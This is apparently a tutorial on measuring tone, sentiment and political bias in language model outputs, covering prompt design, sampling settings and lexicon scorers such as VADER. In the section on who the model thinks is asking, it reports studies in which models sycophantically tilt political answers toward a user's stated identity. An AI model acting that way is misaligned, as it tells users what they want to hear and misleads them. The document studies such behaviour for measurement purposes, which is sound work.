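# Measuring tone and sentiment bias in language model outputs on sensitive topics

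## What sentiment, tone, stance and bias mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about politicians, wars and laws, and their wording can make the subject look better or worse. Researchers, AI companies and journalists test whether a model uses warmer language for one politician, party or country than for another. A common method is to score how positive or negative the wording of each answer is, usually between −1 and +1, and then compare the average sentiment scores.

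Two invented answers to a question about the record of a fictional politician, Senator Hale, differ in tone. The warm one reads, "Senator Hale is a respected legislator whose patient, effective work over three years won the state's nurses a fair wage." The cool one reads, "Senator Hale spent three years on a disputed bill that raised nurses' wages, and critics still complain about its cost." One of the crudest possible scorers subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive words and divides by the total word count. The warm answer has five positive words (respected, patient, effective, won, fair) among twenty, so it scores 5/20 = +0.25. The cool answer has three negative words (disputed, critics, complain) among twenty, so it scores −3/20 = −0.15, a gap of 0.40 between the two.

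Both answers report three years of work and higher pay for nurses, and the scorer correctly detected the difference in wording. But we can't tell from the 0.40 whether the wage was fair, whether the critics exist, or how the model would have described another senator with the same record. We need separate terms to keep these questions distinct.

### The terms

Sentiment is the positive or negative quality of the wording. "The festival was a delight" has positive sentiment, which a reader can see without knowing who ran the festival. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), a survey of the field, gives a harder example, "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis." A newsreader could say this without expressing any feeling, so whoever builds a scorer has to decide beforehand whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral. This problem is very common on sensitive topics. For example,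 a flat and accurate answer about a famine is full of words like "death", which sentiment dictionaries list as negative.

Tone is the attitude and emotion a reader hears in an answer, and it includes sentiment. Mohammad gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. Tone also depends on the reader, since people on opposite sides of a debate can react differently to the same sentence.

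The target is the person, group, country or policy that the prompt asks about. In "What has Senator Hale achieved?" the target is Hale. An answer can be favourable or unfavourable to its target without naming it. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." The tweet praises Bush, but if the target is Donald Trump, it is unfavourable.

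That judgement, for or against a target whatever the wording, is stance. AlDayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, set the two ideas side by side as functions:

Sentiment(T) = {positive, negative, neutral}

Stance(T, U | G) = {favour, against, none}

Here T is the text, U the user who wrote it and G the target. Without G, there is no stance to determine. Mohammad and colleagues point out that the same tweet can be in favour of the target "legalization of abortion" and against the target "pro-life movement". A politely worded text can also oppose its target, as in "The minister's generous and thoughtful plan deserves our thanks, and Parliament should vote it down." A word-counting scorer would rate that sentence as warm.

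The label "none" on a model's answer means that no stance was detected, which is weak evidence that the model is neutral. When Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people judge each of more than 4,000 tweets, the annotators marked fewer than 1% as showing a neutral stance. Far more often, a tweet without a clear stance gave no clue to the writer's view.

Regard is how well or badly a text makes a named person or group look. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with examples such as "XYZ, known for his kindness, had passed away", which is negative in sentiment but positive in regard.

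Slant is the degree to which an answer favours one political side through its content, emphasis or wording. An answer can be calm in tone and still be slanted. For example, "The tax bill would raise wages, simplify filing, help small firms and, some economists add, widen the deficit" lists three benefits and one drawback, and attributes only the drawback to unnamed economists.

These distinctions matter when a tester asks a language model to do the scoring. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 label tweets separately for "sentiment", emotional valence (positive or negative feeling) and stance. The sentiment labels mostly followed the valence labels. A researcher who asked for sentiment but wanted opinion could expect the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. On 2,390 tweets about politicians, hand-labelled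 for support or opposition, all three models did best when the prompt asked for stance. The models are old now, but the advice to name the quality being measured still applies to any judge, human or machine.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Someone who calls a model biased may mean that it treats two targets unequally, that it departs from some reference, or that it is too cheerful or too gloomy about everything. A model's scores can show any one of these without the others.

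Unequal treatment is what most tests of tone look for. The tester writes matched prompts, identical except for the target, and compares the answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, an opening about a friend with a certain occupation and let it write 1,000 continuations for "baker" and 1,000 for "accountant". Google's commercial sentiment scorer rated the baker's continuations as more positive. With S for the score and a and b for the two targets, the standard of equal treatment is

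P(S | a) = P(S | b),

which asks for the same spread of scores as well as the same average. Between baker and accountant, the share of continuations above a given cut-off differed by 13 percentage points, averaged over all cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1.

Answers can differ in more than sentiment. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,600 pairs of prompts. Each pair describes a violation of international law by one country against another, with the two names swapped in the second prompt. A model judge, meaning a language model instructed to rate another model's answers, scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 for unevenness on each of five dimensions: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, the legal standards applied and the assignment of responsibility. Of these, loaded wording comes closest to sentiment. All seven models were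 less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about control pairs such as France and Germany or two fictional states, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on the 15-point total. For some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing the task or rejecting the premise for only one of the two countries, which a sentiment score could miss if the refusal was courteous.

A tester who defines bias as departure from a reference needs a standard from outside the test. One possible standard is public opinion. Abboud and colleagues cite OpinionQA, a 2023 benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues, as evidence that the views in models' multiple-choice answers often fail to represent those of the demographic groups in question. Another is expert opinion, which can differ from public opinion. Suppose 60% of voters support a tariff and 90% of economists oppose it. Whether a model favours or opposes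 the tariff, it departs from the majority view of one group, and the tester cannot determine from the scores which departure should count as bias.

A company can also write the reference itself. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), staff wrote reference answers to illustrate the company's standard of objectivity and used them to check the model judge. Those answers did not score zero on the judge's scale of bias, so an answer with a small positive score may still meet the standard.

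*CLEAR* (2025) describes positivity bias as a tendency of model-written text to sound more positive than human writing. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared conversations written by models with two collections of human chats. The models' utterances were significantly more positive, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from the humans in one collection. The size of the bias varies considerably by model. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) measured sentiment with VADER, which scores text using a dictionary of positive and negative word values. Human text averaged 0.135 per sentence. Google's Gemma, at 0.146, and Meta's Llama, at 0.160, were close to the human figure, while OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.260.

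A model can be too positive overall without favouring anyone. Suppose human writing about Senator Hale and about her rival averages +0.14 for each, and a model's answers average +0.26 for each. The model is too positive by 0.12 but treats the two alike. A second model averages +0.20 for Hale and +0.08 for the rival. Its overall mean matches the human level of +0.14, but it scores Hale 0.12 higher than her rival. Subtracting one target's average from the other's removes a shift that affects both equally, but not one that depends on the material. For example, a model that softens bad news more than it brightens good news will make a disgraced politician and a popular one look closer than they are.

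### Where the method came from and who uses it

Sentiment analysis grew out of work on customer reviews. *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002) sorted 410 reviews of cars, banks, films and travel destinations into recommended and not recommended. Its algorithm took the phrases with adjectives or adverbs, measured how much more strongly each was associated with "excellent" than with "poor", and averaged the results. It classified 74% of all the reviews correctly, with 84% accuracy for cars and 66% for films. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002) trained classifiers on film reviews and encountered negative sentences with no obviously negative word, such as "How could anyone sit through this movie?"

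The method suits reviews because a reviewer is judging one product, and the wording and the stance mostly agree. Researchers then applied it to social media, where the two agree less often because people attack one candidate to support another. From about 2019, with studies by Sheng's and Huang's groups, they applied it to text generated by language models.

Academic researchers still publish VADER averages in 2026. OpenAI took a different route for its own models, with about 500 questions on 100 topics and a model judge that looks for five faults:

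- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The list does not include sentiment. The company reasons that a text can be biased by what it emphasizes or omits, even when every fact in it is correct.

Governments have an interest as buyers. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructed US federal agencies to write "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models, and listed tests with pairs of political prompts as evidence agencies may request from sellers. The demand still stands in late 2026, but agencies apply it unevenly. The Pentagon told its buyers on October 20 that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General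 Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, has mostly dropped the neutrality wording from its own new clause but keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### From prompt to conclusion

A tester reaches a finding such as "the model is biased against Senator Hale" through a series of steps and makes an assumption at each one.

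1. **Choosing targets and prompts.** The tester picks Hale and a second senator and writes matched prompts about them, assuming that the two are comparable and that the prompts resemble what people really ask.
2. **Collecting answers.** A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester gathers many answers. The assumption is that this sample, from one version of the model under one set of settings, resembles what users get.
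3. **Scoring.** A scorer turns each answer into a number. Here the tester assumes validity, which means that the score measures what it is said to measure: the tone in which the model speaks of Hale, and not the grimness of the events she dealt with.
4. **Combining.** The tester reduces the numbers for each senator to one figure, perhaps the mean, perhaps net sentiment (the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones), and assumes that the figure keeps the differences that matter. Ten answers at +0.2 have the same mean as five at +0.4 and five at zero.
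5. **Comparing.** Subtracting one senator's figure from the other's gives the sentiment gap. The tester assumes that chance and small changes of phrasing would not produce a gap as large. Abboud and colleagues checked a version of this assumption by rewording only the opening sentence of their prompts. That alone made the answers differ substantially, and swapping the countries added 1.24 points on top.
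6. **Concluding.** To call the gap bias, the tester has to assume that nothing in the two senators' records justifies it. If Hale took bribes and her colleague did not, cooler answers about Hale may just be accurate.

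## Choosing the prompts and collecting the answers

A tester comparing a model's tone towards two senators must first decide what to ask and how to collect the answers. These choices can change the size of the sentiment gap, and some can change which senator receives the more positive answers.

### Four kinds of prompt

The simplest kind of prompt is a fill-in template, a short opening with a slot for the target. Sheng's group used templates such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and had the model finish each sentence. Only one word differs, so if the continuations reliably differ in tone, that word is the cause. The drawback is that researchers write a few dozen such openings by hand, and some of them, like "The gay person was known for", are likely to elicit a stereotype.

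For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used the openings of English Wikipedia sentences as prompts, because they thought hand-picked prompts could misstate how biased a model is on ordinary text. The 23,679 prompts cover 43 subgroups in five domains: professions (10,195 prompts), race (7,657), gender (3,204), political ideologies (1,984) and religious beliefs (639). To make each prompt, they found a sentence that names the target near its start and cut it off after six to nine words, as in "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The rest of the sentence serves as a human baseline for the model's continuation.

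These openings are more varied than templates, but they make it harder to compare groups. The prompts about Islam and those about Christianity come from different sentences, so a gap between the two may be due to the other words in them. Some groups also have very few prompts, such as Hinduism with only 12.

Dhamala and colleagues gave the models the real names but masked them before scoring, replacing people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ". Suppose a model writes "Communism emphasizes the needs of the poor" and "Conservatism emphasizes the needs of the poor". A scorer trained on texts attacking communism might rate the first sentence lower, and the tester would mistake the scorer's bias for the model's. After masking, both sentences read "XYZ emphasizes the needs of the poor" and must get the same score. Words like "mosque" or "Politburo"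 still reveal the religion or ideology, even in masked text.

For politicians, a tester can ask matched questions about named people. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) combined 573 questions with 22 variations of the prompt to make about 12,600 queries, which they put to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. In some questions, they asked the models to compare the candidates on a trait. The models most often linked Donald Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and frequently linked Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable".

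The way a prompt asks about a person or topic can change the measured tone. In *VIBE*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) had six small and mid-sized models write about 2,613 named people, countries, religions and events, and a model judge rated how positive, intense and powerful each target appeared. They also tested different ways of asking. Changing the situation set up by the prompt moved the ratings by an average distance of 0.342 across three scales from 0 to 1. The kind of change made to the prompt explained 14.1% of the variation in these shifts, and the choice of model explained 1.0%. Two audits that ask about the same politician in different ways may therefore disagree even if they test the same model.

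The fourth kind is a realistic writing task, such as a speech, a profile or a briefing. It most resembles how people use a model, and it lets the model choose which facts to include. That freedom also makes the answers harder to compare.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, used a task of roughly this kind. They asked six commercial models of 2024 to write 200 words on each of 50 demographic groups, and told the model which group the reader belonged to. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the negative sentiment of the text about group j written for audience i, then

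B<sub>j</sub> = max<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ij</sub> − min<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ij</sub>

measures how much the description of group j depends on the reader. If the text about centrists scores 0.70 for a socialist reader, 0.10 for a centrist reader and something in between for everyone else, B is 0.60. We will come back to their results, which concern where the prompt mentions the reader.

### When matched prompts don't match

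Prompts that differ only in a name can still produce answers that differ in tone because the people differ. Take "What has Senator Hale achieved?" and "What has Senator Reyes achieved?" If Hale has served for thirty years and Reyes for one, an accurate answer can include far more praise for Hale. One senator's scandal may also come up even when the question is about education policy.

In May 2024, for example, a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies, two months before Cen and colleagues began their study of that year's election. A model that linked "corrupt" with him more often than with Harris may have reflected the news. It is harder to explain from the record why the models rated all the candidates about the same on "weak" after months of coverage of Joe Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had put a safeguard around the subject.

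A tester can improve the match by pairing politicians who hold the same office, have served for about as long and have had similar scandals. Using many pairs also helps because individual quirks tend to cancel out, though any difference that runs through the whole set will remain. For example, if one party controls the legislature, its members will have passed more bills.

Another solution is to write the record into the prompt. In their test with swapped country names, Abboud and colleagues invented every violation, set it in the future and placed it in towns with names like "Eastville", so that neither country had a real record on the matter. This only partly worked. In 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, one of the Qwen models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries. Three models became more even-handed when told to accept the premise. A real country's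 name is still associated with its history, and a model may treat an invasion by one country as more plausible than an invasion by the other.

### How the design can reverse the result

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how much the conclusion depends on the design. They used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are very old models by now, and compared groups by the ratio

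Ratio = (mean score of group 1) / (mean score of group 2).

They varied the prompt set, the quality measured, the scoring tool, the sampling settings, the length of the text and the choice of samples. The table shows some of their results for GPT-3 as ratios of the score for prompts about women to the score for prompts about men. A ratio above 1 favours women for regard and sentiment but disfavours them for toxicity (abusive or offensive language). The second prompt set, by Nozza and colleagues, uses templates such as "The woman is the most".

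| Measure and tool | BOLD prompts | Nozza templates |
|---|---|---|
| Regard | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, Perspective API | 0.85 | 1.30 |

When scored with VADER, GPT-3's texts were clearly more positive about women on the BOLD prompts and about even on the templates. With DistilBERT, a small neural network trained to classify sentiment, the pattern was reversed. On the BOLD prompts, one toxicity tool rated the texts about women as much more toxic, while the other rated the texts about men as more toxic. All these figures come from the same model at the same settings.

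The other choices mattered as well:

- **Length.** GPT-2's toxicity ratio for women over men on the BOLD prompts rose from 1.07 with 10 new tokens (words or parts of words) to 1.43 with 50. The sentiment ratio barely moved.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random the choice of words is. With 10 new tokens, GPT-2's texts were more toxic for men at a temperature of 0.6 and more toxic for women at 1.0.
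- **Choice of samples.** Counting only the most toxic of 20 continuations per prompt, the ratio for Hispanic and Latino Americans over European Americans was 1.32. Counting the ten most toxic, it fell to 1.05.

Some of these reversals may be noise. Akyürek and colleagues give no margins of error, and a change from 1.03 to 0.99 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 1.83 and 0.85 is much harder to dismiss. Ratios can also exaggerate a difference when the denominator is tiny. The toxicity of texts about Sikhism was 18 times that of texts about Hinduism with 10 new tokens and 3.8 times with 40, but the texts about Hinduism came from just those 12 prompts and had very little toxicity. Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a full grid of results, with prompt sets and sampling settings in the rows and tools in the columns, plus human ratings of a subsample. Readers can then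 see whether the finding holds when the method changes.

### Sampling settings

A language model gives every possible next token a score u and turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature t, the probability of token w is

P(w) = exp(u<sub>w</sub>/t) / Σ<sub>v</sub> exp(u<sub>v</sub>/t).

Suppose only two words can follow "Senator Hale is a": "respected", with a score of 2, and "divisive", with a score of 1. The model writes "divisive" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero it always writes "respected". Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to at least p.

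The average tone can therefore change even when the model stays the same. A later Amazon study by Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, measured this in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, by generating 100 texts per prompt at each of 25 decoding settings. The shares of texts with negative sentiment and negative regard rose with the diversity of the texts, with correlations above 0.83 on templates and above 0.90 on BOLD prompts.

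The gaps between groups shrank instead. As the temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard increased from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, so the gap fell from 11.0 points to 4.8. In some cases the favoured group changed. GPT-2 wrote fewer negative texts about Christians than about Muslims at low values of top-p, but fewer about Muslims above roughly 0.65.

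No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment on models from 2025 and 2026, but several newer studies varied the temperature while measuring something related, and most found small effects. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 ranked 15 countries in nearly the same order at every temperature from 0 to 1. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests for bias in video-game characters' decisions, raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by about 5% at most. *DIF* (2025) reports extra noise and no clear pattern.

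Higher temperatures may shrink the differences that a tester is trying to measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) asked models to answer political questions as different personas, and the personas' positions moved closer together as the temperature rose. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a test of fairness in court cases, models showed fewer statistically significant biases at the higher temperature and were less consistent. The extra randomness may have hidden the biases without removing them, so a tester who samples at a high temperature needs more answers to detect the same gap.

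None of these studies measured the tone of free text, so they don't show how much temperature affects tests of sentiment. I would guess from them that it matters less than it did for GPT-2 but can still change a close result. Testers can't choose the temperature for every model, since OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 series, accept only a temperature of 1, according to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026).

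### Who the model thinks is asking

Language models, like people, describe a politician differently depending on who they are talking to. Even if a prompt doesn't mention the user, the model may still infer who the user is.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, affects audits. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three political questionnaires, then repeated many of the questions with one sentence added in front, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same.

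One study used 500 survey questions on which the parties disagree most and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. When the user gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

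They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance. Turning one set of answers into another means moving probability along the answer scale, and the distance is the smallest possible total of probability moved times how far it moves. They divided this by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. For example, a model that always picks the second of four options is 1/3 away from a group that always picks the first. On this scale, the conservative introduction shifted the answers by 0.081 on average and the progressive one by 0.010, about an eighth as much.

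Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already respond as if the user leans left. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user gave no introduction, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the user, the models described a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of replies, often because of the multiple-choice format.

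The answers clearly depend on the stated user, but I am less convinced that the default lean comes from the model assuming the user is an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried three users with no stated politics on the same 30 questions. Describing the user as a student made almost no difference (−0.008), while "ordinary American" and retiree moved the answers to the right by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If most of the lean came from assuming the user was a left-leaning researcher, describing the user as a retiree should have removed much more of it.

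The models may also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but they argue that it isn't the whole explanation because the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). However, that correlation is based on only six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach a conservative answer, whatever causes it to give one.

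The study scored multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't measure how much the tone of free text would change. Other evidence suggests the effect depends on the subject and the system. Abboud and colleagues told models the user's nationality and found only a small net tendency to favour the user's country, which was statistically significant for one of the seven models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) randomly assigned the user's political identity in 7,500 conversations with six deployed assistants. All six went along with the user on a harmless control topic, pineapple on pizza, so they were able to adapt, and any restraint they showed on politics was a policy.

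The user described in a prompt can change the answer, so a tester can run the same prompts with several user descriptions, and with none, and report the sentiment gap for each. The emotional wording of a prompt can also change the answer and needs its own test.

### What to fix and record

Every answer depends on settings that a reader of the results can't see. The tester should hold them constant across the targets and write them down:

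| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", and the dates of collection |
| Access | The consumer app or the API (the interface for software developers), and the subscription |
| System prompt | The full text, or a note that the company's own hidden one applied |
| Temperature | The value, along with top-p and any reasoning setting |
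| Samples per prompt | How many, and whether all of them count |
| Answer length | Any limit or requested length, and the average for each target |
| Language | The language of the prompts and of the answers |
| Web search | On or off, and the date if on |
| Memory | On or off, and whether each prompt started a new conversation |
| Stated user | Anything the prompt reveals about who is asking |
| Refusals | The number for each target, and any instruction not to refuse |

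The version matters because companies change their models without saying so. Over four months, Cen and colleagues observed both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the answers, some with no public announcement to explain them. If a tester asks about one senator in March and the other in May, an update could cause the entire difference between the answers. Alternating between the targets is safer.

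Testers can easily overlook that a model may answer differently through its API than through its app. Most testers use the API because it is quick and cheap, while most of the public uses the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within seconds of each other. They turned off memory, opened a new browser profile for each trial and disabled web search where they could. The API versions were still 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. On a test of sycophancy, in which the model is given a personal dispute told in two opposite ways, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API queries closed almost none of the accuracy gap, and changing the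 temperature made no significant difference.

Those tests scored correctness and sycophancy rather than tone, but some evidence suggests that tone also differs between the API and the app. According to *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than through the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, while GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Because the difference can vary in size and direction between models, a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount, and a claim about what ChatGPT tells voters has to be based on answers from the app.

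The system prompt is the set of instructions that a company places before the user's message. Neumann and colleagues found that, for five of the six models, descriptions of groups varied more with the reader when the system prompt identified the reader than when the user did. The difference in average B was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335. That model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt named a socialist reader, but gave a neutral description when the user claimed to be a socialist. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not.

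Web search brings in the tone of whatever the model finds that day, but it can also make the answers more consistent. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), the ideological content of answers changed less with temperature when the models worked from retrieved texts. In Chetvergov and colleagues' test, switching between seven languages moved the average ratings by only 0.028, but averaging over many targets could hide large changes for a politician who is popular in one country and hated in another.

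The number of samples needed per prompt depends on the kind of answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their multiple-choice questions three more times, most of the answers were the same, so one sample per question was nearly enough. Free text varies much more, which is why the studies of GPT-2 collected 20, 100 or 1,000 continuations per prompt.

Refusals need their own category, because dropping them from the data can hide that a model would discuss one senator but not another. Cen and colleagues found that GPT models refused the questions about candidates' traits most often and Gemini models least often. Neumann's group avoided refusals by adding "Don't refuse to answer the question" to the prompt. This gives complete data, but on topics where refusals are common, it measures answers that ordinary users might never see.

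## Scoring a single answer

Suppose a tester asks a model whether Senator Hale's asylum law has worked, and the model gives this invented answer:

> Conditions in the old asylum camps were horrible. Senator Hale wrote the law that replaced them. The new shelters are very good, but the asylum courts are awful. For a first attempt, the law is not bad.

Most readers would probably find this answer bleak about the asylum system and mildly favourable to Hale. Some common scorers rate it positive and others negative.

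### Counting opinion words

One of the simplest scorers looks up each word in a list of opinion words. If the text has p positive and n negative words from the list, its score is

p/(p + n),

or 0.5 if it has none. Huang and colleagues used this as one of their three scorers, with Hu and Liu's *Opinion Lexicon* as the list.

The answer about Hale has one positive word (good) and three negative ones (horrible, awful, bad), so it scores 1/4 = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 converts it to a scale from −1 to +1, giving −0.5. Subtracting the negative count from the positive count and dividing by all 37 words would give −0.05, so the two formulas need different cut-offs. The tester should mask the senator's name before scoring, because "hale" also means healthy and a word list may count it as praise.

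The scorer gets "not bad" wrong because it counts only "bad", and it ignores "very". It is also coarse, since a text with four opinion words can get only five possible scores, and a text whose only opinion word is "good" gets the maximum. A score of 0.5 can mean a neutral text or a heated one with equal praise and blame.

Huang and colleagues checked their two trained scorers against one that uses a list of opinion words. The word-list scorer was right on 69.6% of a standard set of film-review sentences, compared with 92.7% for one of the trained scorers. But its list contains no countries or occupations, so it can't have learned a bias against any of them.

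### VADER

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) also accounts for how strong words are and for some grammar. Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 that had a nonzero average rating and on which the raters roughly agreed. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. They then studied 800 strongly worded tweets to find out what makes a sentence more or less intense, and turned the patterns they found into rules.

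The exact numbers are in the version for NLTK, a widely used Python library (Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*):

- **Degree words.** "Very" or "extremely" directly before a rated word moves its rating 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" or "somewhat" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little weaker from two or three words away.
- **Negation.** A word such as "not" or "never" within the three preceding words multiplies the rating by −0.74. "Not bad" is therefore positive, but weaker than "bad" is negative.
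- **Emphasis.** A rated word in capitals gains 0.733 in strength if other words are not in capitals. Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total.
- **"But".** Ratings before the word "but" count half, and ratings after it count one and a half times.

Here are the four rated words in the answer:

| Word | Rating | After "very" or "not" | After the "but" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
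| horrible | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| good | +1.9 | +2.193 | +1.097 |
| awful | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| bad | −2.5 | +1.85 | +2.775 |
| Sum | −5.1 | −0.457 | −0.379 |

The last step squeezes the sum x into the range from −1 to +1:

score = x/√(x² + 15) = −0.379/√15.14 = −0.10.

Whether −0.10 counts as negative depends on the label threshold, the score at which a text stops being neutral. The answer is negative by the usual thresholds of ±0.05, listed on the package's PyPI page, *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, but neutral by the ±0.5 thresholds that Dhamala and colleagues used for BOLD.

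VADER also reports the shares of the text that are positive, negative and neutral, which here are 0.133, 0.142 and 0.725. These shares are worth keeping because a text with no rated words would also score near zero, but its neutral share would be 1.

Some of the rules misfire on the kind of prose that chatbots write. "Despite" is on the list of negations, so "despite horrible conditions" scores +0.43. In NLTK's version, the first "but" in the text halves the weight of every word before it and increases the weight of every word after it, including those in later sentences. Moving the third sentence of the answer to the front changes none of its words or claims, yet the score falls from −0.10 to −0.60 because "horrible" now comes after "but".

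Repeated words cause another error. To find a word's neighbours, the NLTK code looks up the first place the word occurs. If the model adds a fifth sentence, "The food is bad," the code looks up the earlier "bad", which has "not" in front of it, and scores the new complaint as praise. The score of the whole answer rises from −0.10 to +0.53.

### Why long answers drift towards −1 or +1

VADER adds up its ratings and doesn't divide by the number of words. If a text has k rated words with an average rating of m after the rules, then x = km and the score is

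km/√(k²m² + 15) = m/√(m² + 15/k²).

As k grows, 15/k² shrinks towards zero and the score approaches +1 for any positive m and −1 for any negative m. With 100 rated words, an average rating of only +0.05 gives a score of 0.79.

To see what this does to a comparison, take two texts made up of "good" (1.9) and "awful" (−2.0) in fixed proportions and lengthen them:

| Rated words | 60% good, 40% awful | 80% good, 20% awful | Gap |
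|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The p/(p + n) score would be 0.6 for the first text and 0.8 for the second at every length. With VADER, a real difference in balance almost disappears in long texts, and a false difference can appear between texts with the same balance. If a model writes five rated words about Hale and twenty about another senator, both in the same 60:40 mixture, the second senator's VADER score is more than twice Hale's.

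Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on tweets and on single sentences from reviews and newspaper editorials. The package's demonstration splits longer texts into sentences before scoring them. A tester who runs VADER on a 400-word answer all at once is using it outside the conditions it was designed for.

### BOLD's weighted average and the emotion ratings

Dividing by the number of words prevents the drift but brings the opposite problem, since most words in any text are close to neutral and pull a plain average towards zero. Dhamala and colleagues reduced this effect by giving stronger words more weight. If w<sub>i</sub> is the rating of word i, and sgn(w<sub>i</sub>) is its sign (+1 or −1), the score of the text is

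Σ sgn(w<sub>i</sub>)w<sub>i</sub>² / Σ |w<sub>i</sub>|.

This is an average in which each word is weighted by its strength. A word rated 0 adds nothing to the numerator or denominator, so adding neutral words to an answer doesn't change its score.

For illustration, dividing VADER's four ratings by 4 gives horrible −0.625, good +0.475, awful −0.5 and bad −0.625 on a scale from −1 to +1. The numerator is −0.391 + 0.226 − 0.25 − 0.391 = −0.806, the denominator is 2.225, and the score is −0.36. A plain average over all 37 words is −0.03. Like the word count, the formula has no rule for "not", so it counts "not bad" as negative.

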